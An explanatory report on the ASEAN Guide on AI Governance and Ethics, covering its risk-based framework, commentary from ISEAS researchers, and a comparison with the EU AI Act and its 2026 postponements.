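# Joanne Lin and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

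## What is the ASEAN guide, and how does it work?

Joanne Lin is a senior fellow at ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (ISEAS), a Singapore research institute on Southeast Asia, and coordinates its ASEAN Studies Centre. She worked at the secretariat of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) from 2015 to 2021 and headed its external relations division, according to the profile *Joanne Lin* at the MIT Center for International Studies. That post gave her a good view of how ASEAN's governments agree on a common text and what they do with it afterwards. When nobody can enforce a text, its effect depends mostly on what governments do after agreeing to it.

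The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* is a voluntary handbook for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it at their meeting in Singapore on 1–2 February 2024. Most of its 86 pages cover what a company or public agency should do before and after it deploys an AI system. Two shorter chapters contain recommendations for governments and for ASEAN itself.

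### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN, founded in 1967, had ten members when the ministers endorsed the guide and has had eleven since Timor-Leste joined in 2025. The members decide by consensus and refer matters to their leaders' summit when they cannot reach it. There is no regional legislature. The annexes to the ASEAN Charter (ASEAN, 2007) list the digital ministers' meeting among ASEAN's ministerial bodies, but place the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly among outside "entities associated with ASEAN". Even to implement the Charter, ASEAN relies on member states to take the necessary measures, including domestic legislation, under Article 5. While the European Union could pass a binding regulation, the EU AI Act, ASEAN's digital ministers could offer only soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that cannot by themselves be enforced by any court or regulator.

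The members also differ widely in wealth and, accordingly, in digital capacity. Singapore is among the richest countries in the world per head, while Myanmar is among the poorest in Asia. In ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), adopted at the same meeting, the ministers recalled their leaders' mandate to narrow "the regional digital gap". In its notice *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council attributed the guide's light touch partly to these differences.

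Before the meeting, ASEAN's digital masterplan for 2021 to 2025 already included a regional policy of best-practice guidance on AI. In the ministers' joint statement, ASEAN (2024) described the guide as "a practical and implementable tool" for the trusted deployment of AI.

All the member states took part in developing the guide, according to its conclusion, but Singapore's influence is clear. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies lists Singapore's communications ministry as the responsible organisation in its entry *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2025). The four parts of the guide's framework also match, nearly word for word, the four areas in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC).

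### Purpose, audience and scope

ASEAN intends the guide to help organisations in the region design, develop and deploy AI responsibly, and to make different countries' AI frameworks more compatible. Its intended readers include developers, who design or produce AI systems, and deployers, who use systems built in-house or bought from others. Most of the advice is for deployers. The final chapters are for governments, although ASEAN encourages national authorities to consult the whole guide when they make policy.

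Adoption is voluntary, and organisations face no penalty for ignoring the guide, which does not change existing laws or legal duties. Following it may help an organisation earn more trust from its customers and bring its practices closer to international standards. ASEAN calls the guide "a living document" that its sectoral bodies are to review periodically with industry.

The guide covers "traditional AI technologies in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Traditional AI learns from data to perform tasks such as classifying items or making recommendations, whereas generative AI produces content, as ASEAN (2025) later explained in its separate guide to generative AI. The earlier guide does not keep strictly to traditional AI, since one of its six use cases concerns the large language models that Singapore's government builds for its own use. It also does not define "dual-use",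 the usual term for technology with both civilian and military uses, and its wording leaves unclear whether such applications are in scope.

Seven principles come before the practical advice:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when an AI system is in use, what data it uses and what part it plays in a decision, and should be able to follow the reasons for its output.
- Fairness and equity: deployers should test for bias and correct it, so that automated decisions do not deepen existing discrimination.
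- Security and safety: developers and deployers should reduce known risks of harm and protect the system against attack.
- Human-centricity: AI should serve human well-being and should not manipulate its users or exploit the vulnerable.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations should handle personal data lawfully, control who has access to it and keep it accurate.
- Accountability and integrity: deployers should answer for what their systems decide and put errors right.
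- Robustness and reliability: a system should perform consistently and cope with faulty or unexpected input.

Almost all of this will be familiar to readers of other AI principles, and ASEAN acknowledges that the drafters consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Commission's ethics guidelines. The framework that follows is more specific.

### Internal governance

The first of the guide's four parts covers who inside an organisation is responsible for AI. A deployer can adapt its existing risk management or set up something new, such as an ethics board with members from law, technology, philosophy and other fields. Harder cases should go to people with more authority. ASEAN borrows a three-level example from the GSM Association, the mobile operators' trade body. Staff need defined roles and enough training to interpret a system's output.

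How much of this structure to build depends on the organisation. A business that has to react quickly may do better to leave decisions with its operating teams, and ASEAN concedes that a central board may be "too onerous" for a small company, which can concentrate on the risks the board would have managed. Singapore's government, for example, supervises its product teams lightly. They may experiment freely with language models, but need approval from a central group before testing with outside users and again before full release.

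### How much human involvement?

The second part contains the guide's main decision procedure, a risk-based approach that matches the strictness of safeguards to the likelihood and severity of harm. A deployer first decides what the system is for, then estimates how likely and how severe harm would be, and uses the two estimates to choose one of three levels of human involvement.

| Level | Who decides | Example in the guide |
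|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person, with the AI system's output as one input | A doctor makes the diagnosis after seeing a prediction |
| Human-over-the-loop | The AI system, while a person supervises and can step in | A driver stays ready to take over a car in self-driving mode |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI system, with no option of human override | An algorithm recommends products to shoppers |

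Severity includes damage to lives and livelihoods, breaches of privacy and harm to the integrity of markets. The number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible also matter. Some dangers appear only at scale. For example, if enough investors take advice from the same stock-picking system, they may all trade alike and make the market more volatile. ASEAN sets no numerical thresholds, because what counts as harm and how to calculate it vary by sector.

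The estimates of severity and probability determine a system's risk tier. A minimal-risk system is low on both and may run with very little human intervention, though users should still have information about it. A person should have full or supervisory control of a medium-risk system, depending on the system and the industry. A system is high risk if severity, probability or both are high, and it should be under close human control. When both are high, the general advice is to keep a human in the loop.

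The tiers don't fit neatly onto the accompanying diagram, a square with four boxes that pair high or low severity with high or low probability. The definition of high risk covers three boxes and minimal risk takes the fourth, leaving none for medium risk. A deployer has to treat severity and probability as sliding scales and judge where the middle lies, so two companies with the same product could reach different answers in good faith.

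The level of human oversight depends on what is practical as well as on the square. ASEAN notes that a human in the loop would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in a driverless vehicle, though both can do serious harm. A person's presence also doesn't guarantee a real check. Someone who approves the output of an accurate system all day may get used to clicking "approve" and miss the occasional error, a habit known as automation bias.

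### Operations and communication

Operations management, the longest part, covers five stages of an AI system's life: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, modelling, analysing the outcome, and deployment with monitoring. The risk assessment should come at the start, before anyone collects data. ASEAN then describes six kinds of bias to look for, including proxy bias, where developers leave out a characteristic such as race but keep other data that correlate with it. ASEAN says developers should reasonably avoid using gender or ethnicity to drive decisions, but encourages them to keep such data to check whether the results are fair.

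At the modelling stage, the guide allows for technical limits. Some models are "black boxes", whose workings even experts cannot easily explain. In such cases a deployer can instead explain the effect of a decision, or document that the system gives the same result in the same circumstances. It can also offer a counterfactual, such as telling a loan applicant that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. The guide accepts that a deployer may disclose less to protect commercial secrets or to avoid revealing to fraudsters how fraud detection works. Before release, the developers test the system with unexpected inputs, and the deployer checks that it is fair and fit for its purpose. Monitoring continues after release because live data drift away from the training data.

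The fourth part concerns the people affected. Deployers should consider disclosing that they use AI, what it is for and how it affects decisions about users. They should provide a channel for complaints and corrections, and let people request a review of decisions that have materially affected them. If a fully automated decision may have a significant impact, ASEAN considers it reasonable to offer review by a human. Letting people opt out of AI altogether is a weaker expectation, which depends on the risk, whether the decision is reversible, and the cost of running a second system in parallel. Employees count as stakeholders too, and deployers should try to redesign jobs before making them redundant.

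### The risk assessment template

An annex presents the framework as a form, which ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide by PDPC. Four of the form's 39 questions cover the objectives of using AI, and the rest fall under the four parts of the framework, including 23 under operations management. Each question comes with practices to consider and an empty box for the response.

Some questions need only a yes or a no, such as whether the organisation has defined a clear purpose for the system, while others are open. Question 3.1 is about the probability and severity of harm, and 3.2 covers the appropriate level of human involvement, so teams record the framework's central judgement in these two answers. The form has no scoring or pass mark, and the organisation does not have to show it to anyone outside. It is useful because it makes a team write down its reasons, which helps if an auditor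 or an aggrieved customer later asks for them. The form lacks guidance in a few places. For the question about systemic bias from data collection devices, for example, the column of suggested practices contains only "N.A."

### UCARE.AI and the hospital bill

The guide ends with six use cases. Three come from Singapore, two from the government and one from the start-up UCARE.AI. The others come from Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments group, Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, and EY, the global professional services firm. Only the Aboitiz case has an entry for each of the four parts, and two of those entries are a single sentence long. The UCARE.AI case is more detailed. The company built a system that predicts a patient's hospital bill before admission, and the Parkway group uses it in its four Singapore hospitals.

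For internal governance, UCARE.AI assigned each project two data science leads, who developed models for the same problem at the same time. An internal team that included the chief executive validated the results, and medical advisers checked the outputs. The client then tested the models blind, and a quality team did a final review before deployment.

The guide has no entry on human involvement for UCARE.AI. According to an earlier account in PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, financial counsellors at the hospitals went through the estimated bill with patients before or on the day of admission, though PDPC does not classify this as any of the three levels of human involvement. The severity of harm looks modest by the guide's test, since a wrong estimate hurts a patient's finances rather than their health. For six procedures, Parkway also promised to charge the price first quoted, so the hospital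 would bear the cost of an underestimate instead of the patient.

The operations entries are the most detailed. UCARE.AI obtained consent for personal data, encrypted the sensitive parts and anonymised client data before using it. It built a separate model for each client from that client's records, invited hospital staff to test the system, and kept updating it after release. The reported accuracy is 82%, but neither ASEAN nor PDPC explains how close an estimate must be to count as accurate. The entry on bias is weaker still, amounting to a claim that machine predictions are objective and so escape human bias. That claim is hard to reconcile with the guide's own warning that training data can carry human bias into a system.

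UCARE.AI disclosed the model's parameters to its clients and told patients about the use of AI. Client software can request the main factors behind any prediction, and clients who doubt an estimate can report their concerns to the company.

This fairly shows how the framework works in practice, but it isn't evidence that the guide changed anyone's behaviour. Parkway deployed the system in November 2018, and PDPC described the case in nearly the same words in 2020 to illustrate Singapore's framework.

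### Recommendations to governments and to ASEAN

The five national recommendations are mostly about growing an AI industry, and none is to pass an AI law or create an AI regulator. ASEAN advises governments to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote tools for testing AI systems, and inform citizens about the technology's benefits and risks. It suggests, for example, that governments could release selected public data for developers to use, or open "sandboxes" where researchers can pilot products under official supervision. It also says that workers who lose their jobs to AI should get retraining and help finding other work.

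One of the guide's three regional recommendations is to compile a compendium of further use cases, in the hope that organisations without AI governance will copy those that have it. Another, which ASEAN carried out in 2025, is to adapt the guide to generative AI, whose risks include deepfakes, convincing falsehoods and leaks of training data.

The remaining recommendation is an ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, with a representative from each member state. Its suggested tasks are to develop regional governance tools, support policies on skills and start-ups, connect researchers with ASEAN, and propose updates as the technology changes. It could also advise countries that want to adopt only parts of the guide. In their joint statement, the ministers welcomed the proposal for a group under their senior officials, with generative AI among its first subjects. In the declaration of 2 February,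 ASEAN committed to establishing one "to provide guidance on implementing AI governance frameworks". The proposed group could only offer guidance, with no authority to inspect companies or make member states follow the guide.

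## What has Joanne Lin said, and how do ISEAS publications judge the guide?

Lin has written or co-written 83 articles for Fulcrum, ISEAS's commentary site, but there is no known commentary by her on the guide. AI is not among her usual subjects, which a speaker biography from the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists as ASEAN's institutions, external relations and political-security developments.

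Lin's only documented link to ISEAS's work on the guide is an acknowledgement in *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (Fong 2023). Kristina Fong, an economist at the ASEAN Studies Centre, wrote the paper while ASEAN was still preparing the guide, and thanked Lin and another colleague for their comments and suggestions. People often thank colleagues who disagree with them, so this doesn't show what Lin thinks of the guide. In Fong's later paper on the finished guide, ISEAS states that the author alone is responsible for the views expressed.

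### Lin on who gains from AI

In October 2025, Lin told The Straits Times that AI was "more likely to widen gaps" in Southeast Asia in the near term. She was talking about the economic gains from AI, and the article, *Asean is already economically divided. AI will make it worse*, does not mention the guide.

Lin points out that ASEAN members differ in digital skills, data governance, the reliability of their electricity, the price of internet access and how easily firms can use cloud computing. She therefore expects AI to raise productivity sooner in advanced digital economies. In other economies she expects "slower, patchier gains", because AI is harder to adopt outside the major cities and without the support of large companies. If AI divides the region, she argued, supply chains will concentrate in a few digital hubs, firms in lagging economies will struggle to join them, and ASEAN will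 move more slowly towards a single market.

The newspaper also reported figures that mostly fit these remarks. According to OECD data, Singapore had attracted US$8.4 billion in AI venture capital, three-quarters of ASEAN's total, while Indonesia had attracted just under US$2 billion. The consultancy BCG estimated that Singapore had 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.5 in Malaysia and about 0.2 in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

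A 2024 study by the shopping platform Lazada and the research firm Kantar found that 42% of online sellers in Indonesia and Vietnam used AI tools, compared with 39% in Singapore and Thailand, 32% in the Philippines and 26% in Malaysia. Indonesia and Vietnam are much poorer than Singapore, which suggests that cheap tools spread more evenly than money and expertise. This doesn't refute Lin, since people who sell online already have the connection that she says others lack. The figures also don't cover Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, where her argument should apply most.

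Lin did not expect ASEAN to close the gap by itself. She said national development plans would determine broadband access and IT literacy, although ASEAN could help through initiatives such as the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding digital trade agreement then under negotiation. The guide can probably do less, because it is a handbook and cannot supply electricity or broadband.

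### Kristina Fong on costs and skills

Fong (2024) assessed the guide in *From Paper to Practice*, four months after the ministers endorsed it. She thinks a light touch suits such an uneven region, where anything more ambitious would "miss the mark", but warns that it could also make the guide ineffective.

Fong gives the guide most credit for starting a regional discussion. By her count, only Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific policies on AI governance. Four other members mentioned the subject in broader plans, and Brunei and Laos had done neither. The four countries with policies also differed in approach. Indonesia's guidelines were voluntary and only for businesses, while Thailand was attempting mandatory standards. Because AI services cross borders, Fong sees value in common minimum safeguards. She also approves of the guide's emphasis on human involvement, which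 she thinks makes it possible to hold someone accountable. She compares human override to a circuit breaker, which lets people take over when a system causes harm.

Fong worries mainly about cost, because an organisation that follows the guide will need technical, risk management and compliance staff. She cites research on data protection rules, which found that large organisations spent more in total but the smallest spent the most per employee. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance tool over many employees, while a small one may have to hire consultants. She concludes that the guide could widen the gap between large and small companies.

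This evidence is indirect because it comes from laws that firms had to obey. Since the guide is voluntary, the more likely danger is that small firms won't follow it and will lose customers to larger rivals with a reputation for safe AI. Fong herself expects early adopters to gain this advantage.

Even a firm with money may struggle to hire the kinds of privacy and cybersecurity specialists the guide's safeguards depend on. In a 2024 survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, 41% of openings in privacy compliance and technical privacy took more than three months to fill. ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity professionals, estimated a worldwide shortage of four million such professionals in 2023, including 2.7 million in the Asia-Pacific region. None of these figures is specific to Southeast Asia or to AI.

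Fong adds that a government and the businesses in its country may not be equally ready for AI. Singapore leads the region in the Government AI Readiness Index of the consultancy Oxford Insights. But Cisco, the network equipment maker, rated 71% of the organisations it surveyed in Indonesia as fully or moderately prepared for AI, compared with 48% in Singapore. As Fong notes, Cisco measured how prepared business leaders felt, so Singapore's managers may have higher standards. Cisco also surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees, which leaves out the small firms she is most concerned about.

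To keep costs manageable, Fong would introduce safeguards in stages, starting with the riskiest uses or with industries such as finance and healthcare. The guide uses risk mainly to decide how much humans should be involved, whereas Fong would also use it to decide which safeguards can be introduced later. Governments could help small firms with temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training.

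Fong also wants more attention to what happens after harm occurs. Governments could, for example, amend copyright law to cover AI-generated content, which would be quicker than drafting a new act. Such remedies depend on working courts and regulators, and she accepts that the remedies may be viable only in the more developed ASEAN members for now. On the World Bank rule-of-law measure she uses, ASEAN's high-income members had an average percentile rank of 89, while Myanmar's was below 6.

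Fong notes that the guide covers traditional AI and that ChatGPT had made the debate more urgent, but she does not list the omission of generative AI among the drawbacks. Emerald's short briefing *ASEAN AI Guide is a modest but notable step* (2024) even treats the guide's broad coverage as a safe strategy in a region with such disparities in technology. But some of Fong's own examples, deepfakes and disputes over AI-generated content, come from generative AI, so the guide was weakest on harms she most wanted remedied.

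### Ngo Di Lan's case for binding rules

Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, wants ASEAN to go further than the guide. In *Beyond the Guide*, a 2024 Fulcrum commentary, he calls it "a crucial first step" and praises its risk-based approach for leaving organisations room to adapt. He doubts it will be enough, because members are at very different stages of digital development and AI may displace many workers. He also notes that the EU AI Act and rivalry between the major powers could put conflicting pressures on the region.

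Ngo asks ASEAN to set up the proposed working group promptly and to have each member appoint an AI ambassador. The ambassadors would promote AI governance at home and represent domestic concerns in the group, which would monitor progress and deal with ASEAN's outside partners. Fong also supports the group and would give it a short list of priorities and a timeline with milestones. The two proposals go well together because each member would have a named person responsible for delivering those priorities, though the group could still only advise.

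Ngo also wants a regional effort to teach people how to work with AI. He points out that 60% of Southeast Asians are under 35. He would add AI ethics and governance to school curricula along with technical skills. ASEAN could also set up training exchanges with partner countries that are further ahead.

Ngo's boldest proposal is for talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, particularly in the military. He is most concerned about weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which could start a conflict by accident or escalate one. He would also include other high-risk uses, such as relying on the most advanced models for critical decisions.

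Fong fears that binding rules imposed from above would not match what firms can manage. She would reserve stricter regulation for matters such as crimes committed with AI. She and Ngo disagree less than it seems, because she is mainly discussing businesses and he armed forces. The guide is for non-military applications, so a treaty on weapons would cover uses that the guide leaves out and would not turn its existing advice into law.

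### Does flexibility help the weakest members?

The ASEAN guides may help a government that has no working regulator and would gain little from rules it cannot enforce, because it can borrow from their text. An article on LawTech.Asia, a law and technology site, makes this case, calling the guides good regional resources on which governments can base their own frameworks. A country with few specialists could then adapt the parts it needs without copying European, Chinese or American rules.

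Survey evidence offers some support for leniency. For *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) asked 2,008 people from government, business, research and civil society what impedes deeper economic integration. About 30% blamed members' limited capacity to implement agreements, and another 30% blamed gaps in economic development. Only 12% chose a lack of political will. If the same is true of AI, most delay comes from inability, and pressure alone would achieve little. But the question was not about AI, and a fifth of the respondents worked for governments, which have a reason to blame inability rather than unwillingness.

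While governments don't have to report on their progress, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether one that hasn't acted is unable or unwilling. Brunei had no AI governance policy in Fong's 2024 count, but Fong later reported in Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia* that it had released its own guide by the end of 2025. This is encouraging, but Brunei is a rich country, so its progress is weak evidence that Laos or Myanmar could do the same.

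Waiting also has drawbacks. According to GMA News, Piti Srisangnam, executive director of the ASEAN Foundation, said in February 2026 that AI use was growing "faster than our systems' ability to guide it". Flexibility probably spares the weakest members from passing laws they can't apply, but it doesn't give them the staff or money to pass better ones. Lin said in a 2026 interview with Awani Global, a current affairs programme, that ASEAN has to show it can "move from convening to delivery", and that this will take stronger capacity to implement its decisions. She was discussing ASEAN in general, but the point applies to the guide too.

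### Could ASEAN agree on a binding treaty?

Ngo admits that binding measures would be "far more challenging" to agree on than voluntary guidance, but consensus does not rule them out. ASEAN signed an upgrade of its trade in goods agreement in October 2025 (Lin, Martinus and Fong, 2025, *47th ASEAN Summit*), and the World Economic Forum (2026) counts "substantive agreement" on DEFA among ASEAN's 2025 milestones. However, these are economic agreements from which every member hopes to profit.

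Agreement on security is harder to reach. Lin and colleagues saw no breakthrough on a code of conduct for the South China Sea, on which ASEAN and China began formal talks in 2018. The parties had still not settled the area it would cover, its legal status or how to enforce it. Those talks are an imperfect comparison because they include China. A closer one is the 1995 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Southeast Asia, which all ten governments in the region at the time signed. But none of them had nuclear weapons to give up, whereas some of their armed forces may well want autonomous weapons. Cambodia and Thailand clashed on their border in 2025, and the conflict in Myanmar continues. Because ASEAN decides by consensus, any of these governments could block a treaty, and all of them have reasons to keep their military options open.

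A formula called "ASEAN minus X" gets round a reluctant member by letting willing members go first, and the others may join later. The Lowy Institute's *ASEAN minus X* presents it as a way to stop the most reluctant government from deciding how fast the others move. But the ASEAN Charter provides for the formula only in economic commitments, and members must first agree by consensus to use it. Willing governments could sign a weapons treaty among themselves, but it would not bind the neighbours they were most worried about.

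For civilian AI, DEFA is a more promising route. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), proposes writing AI commitments into DEFA, which would spare ASEAN a separate negotiation. Much would still depend on the details. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in June 2026 that the mechanisms for data flows under DEFA "still have to be worked out" (ministry transcript, *Panel Discussion Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Economic Summit*). Binding commitments on AI in trade therefore look achievable, if slow, but they would not cover the autonomous weapons that Ngo most wants to restrict.

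## How does the guide differ from the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is the kind of binding law that ASEAN would struggle to agree on. It applies directly in all 27 EU member states, and companies that break it can face large fines. Internationally, most regulators have preferred ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU itself began with non-binding ethics guidelines in 2019, which ASEAN's drafters later consulted.

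| | ASEAN guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| Addressed to | Mainly deployers, but also developers and policymakers | Suppliers, deployers, importers, distributors and some manufacturers |
| Who sets the risk level | The organisation, case by case | The law, mostly by type of use |
| Banned uses | None | A short list, including most emotion detection at work |
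| Enforcement | None | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

Both instruments leave out military AI, so the Act would not meet Ngo's concern about autonomous weapons either.

### Who decides what is risky?

The EU AI Act is risk-based (European Commission, 2025), as is the ASEAN guide, though people often contrast ASEAN's approach with a strict European one. The Act bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it mainly requires disclosure that they are AI, and it leaves most of the rest alone.

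The main difference is who judges the risk. EU legislators listed certain high-risk uses in an annex, including recruitment and the assessment of students. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high risk. Under the guide, each deployer estimates the severity and probability of harm for itself.

A fixed list is more predictable, but it can include harmless software. The Act therefore exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A supplier that relies on this exemption must record its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. So European companies must still use some judgement, but an authority can ask to see their reasoning.

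### Bans, inspections and fines

The guide advises against manipulating users or exploiting vulnerable people, but has no list of forbidden systems. The Act bans some forms of manipulation and practices such as social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them unfairly as a result.

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

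Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists three maximum fines from the amended text: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for neglecting its duties on a high-risk system.

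A Southeast Asian company that misuses personal data can break national law whether or not it follows the guide. ASEAN cites data protection rules in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU originally planned to apply all of it by August 2027. In July 2026, weeks before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

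| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including duties to tell people about AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
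| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay gave suppliers of recruitment tools 16 more months and makers of regulated products another year. The European Union explained that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. It also softened the AI literacy duty. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

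The same amendments made the Act stricter in one respect. The new bans cover both tools made to produce the forbidden images and general image generators that can foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Suppliers of generative AI on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking its output as artificial.

### Screening job applicants

Suppose a company buys software that scores applicants' CVs against a job description and shows the recruiter the best five. The European Commission gives almost the same example and classes the software as high risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. In *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald warned employers that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, they can't escape the high-risk rules merely by adding a human reviewer. Software that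 only schedules interviews or checks a professional licence against an official register is exempt.

The supplier must do most of its work before the sale. It must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also assess whether the system conforms to the Act, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark that shows conformity with EU rules, and register the system, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The supplier of a CV tool can do the conformity assessment itself, because among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. After the sale, the supplier must monitor the system and correct any faults.

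The employer has its own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* gives in full. It must:

- use the software according to the supplier's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system;
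- suspend use, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under the EU AI Act, a rejected applicant can complain to the authorities and ask the employer to explain what part the software played in the decision. The Act also lets member states pass laws that protect workers better than it does, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

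These high-risk duties will not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027. A tool already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, and its supplier can keep selling new copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore still be using an exempt tool years later. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

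A company in Jakarta that follows the guide would start by estimating the possible harm. ASEAN says that screening résumés with AI could perpetuate discrimination, and notes that algorithms have discriminated against female job applicants. An unfair rejection can damage someone's livelihood, and the software may repeat the mistake with every similar applicant. A careful company would probably rate the risk as high and leave the decision to a recruiter who understands how the software reached its scores.

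The company would then test whether the scores differ unfairly between men and women or between ethnic groups. It would also check that the supplier had trained the software on enough data from the region and in the right languages. ASEAN suggests requiring the supplier to provide such information in the contract. The company could ask for a model card, a short document describing a model's intended use and test performance. If it buys a standard product and can't get these details, it should consider how much risk the missing information creates.

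Finally, the company would tell applicants about the software and let them ask a person to review a fully automated rejection. Much of this resembles what the Act will require, and a company can do it now. But another company could use the same guide, decide that serious harm was unlikely and let the software reject people by itself. No authority would check that decision under the guide, and the applicants might never know about it.

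### When a Southeast Asian firm falls under the Act

Some companies in the region will have to follow the Act whatever their governments decide, because it covers suppliers and deployers outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains that without this rule, a European company could send data abroad, have a contractor process them with a high-risk system and receive the results without anyone having to comply.

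An outsourcing firm in Manila that uses software to rank applicants for a German employer would therefore probably fall under the Act, even with no office in Europe. It would not if it used the software only to fill jobs in the Philippines. The law firm Faegre Drinker draws a similar conclusion in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* about American and British companies that assess candidates in the EU.

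The guide may help such firms prepare for the Act. A company that has already tested for bias, trained its reviewers and recorded its reasons has done part of the work. It would still need to meet the Act's formal requirements, because completing the guide's template does not prove compliance with EU law.

### Why did ASEAN choose guidance?

There is no ASEAN-wide law because ASEAN has no regional legislature. Individual governments could still pass their own laws, as Vietnam has since done, and their other reasons matter more in whether they do so.

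One concern is that ASEAN members differ in their capacity to enforce a law like the Act. Enforcement needs officials who can examine technical documents, and several members have few of them. The EU's experience supports this concern, since even its much richer members were late in setting up the authorities the Act requires.

Governments also want investment. In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) called the guide "business-friendly" and cited a forecast by the consultancy Kearney that AI could raise the region's GDP by 10–18%, or as much as US$1 trillion, by 2030. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies with an interest in light rules, praised the region's approach as pragmatic rather than "fear-based". Kearney's forecast is of AI's effect on GDP, and doesn't show that voluntary guidance would attract more investment than clear law. Some investors may prefer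 binding rules if these make their duties easier to predict.

In 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, EU officials toured Asia to persuade governments to adopt similar rules, including duties to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content, Reuters reported. Southeast Asian officials replied that the EU was regulating too early, before anyone fully understood AI's harms.

The postponements of 2026 partly support them, because the EU had set deadlines that neither its standards bodies nor its member states could meet. But the EU delayed the recruitment rules for practical reasons, not because it had concluded that the risks were imaginary. Its new bans on sexual images also suggest that waiting can allow harm, since people were already using AI to abuse others in this way before the bans.

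### Should the rules be binding?

One argument for binding rules is that a company that buys poor screening software saves money, while much of the harm falls on the people it wrongly rejects. They usually can't see how the software works, and they can't take their business elsewhere as a dissatisfied customer could. A voluntary guide doesn't change this incentive, and the companies most likely to follow it are those that were already careful.

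Binding rules also help honest companies. If every supplier has to test for bias, those that do don't lose sales to cheaper rivals that skip it. Small employers benefit too, because they have little power to make a large software company disclose anything by contract. The Act requires the supplier to give every customer instructions and information about the system.

But complying with a binding law takes money and skilled staff even when a system does no harm. Fong worried that small firms would struggle with the cost of the voluntary guide, and they would have less room to adapt under a binding law. The EU lets smaller firms submit simpler documentation for this reason. Legislators may also draw the categories badly when a technology is new and can take years to correct them, while a guide is easier to update, at least in principle.

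A government can also use guidance as a trial, seeing what local companies find workable and later turning the best parts into law. A strict law that nobody enforces may be worse than openly voluntary guidance, because it burdens the companies that obey it and gives the public a false sense of protection.

The choice between guidance and binding rules depends largely on whether companies will act without compulsion and whether the state could enforce a law. The case for binding rules on hiring software looks stronger where there is a capable regulator, because the harm is serious and the victims have little power to protect themselves. Guidance may be enough for a low-risk use such as recommending products. A government without a capable regulator could start with one or two duties that are easy to check, such as telling applicants about the software and giving them a person to complain to.

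## What have member states done with the guide?

Fong surveyed AI policy in Southeast Asia again in Fulcrum in February 2026, two years after the ministers endorsed the guide. She reported that six of the ten members had some form of AI strategy before the guide came out, a broader category than the specific governance policies she had counted in 2024. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had none. By the end of 2025, only Brunei of those four had one.

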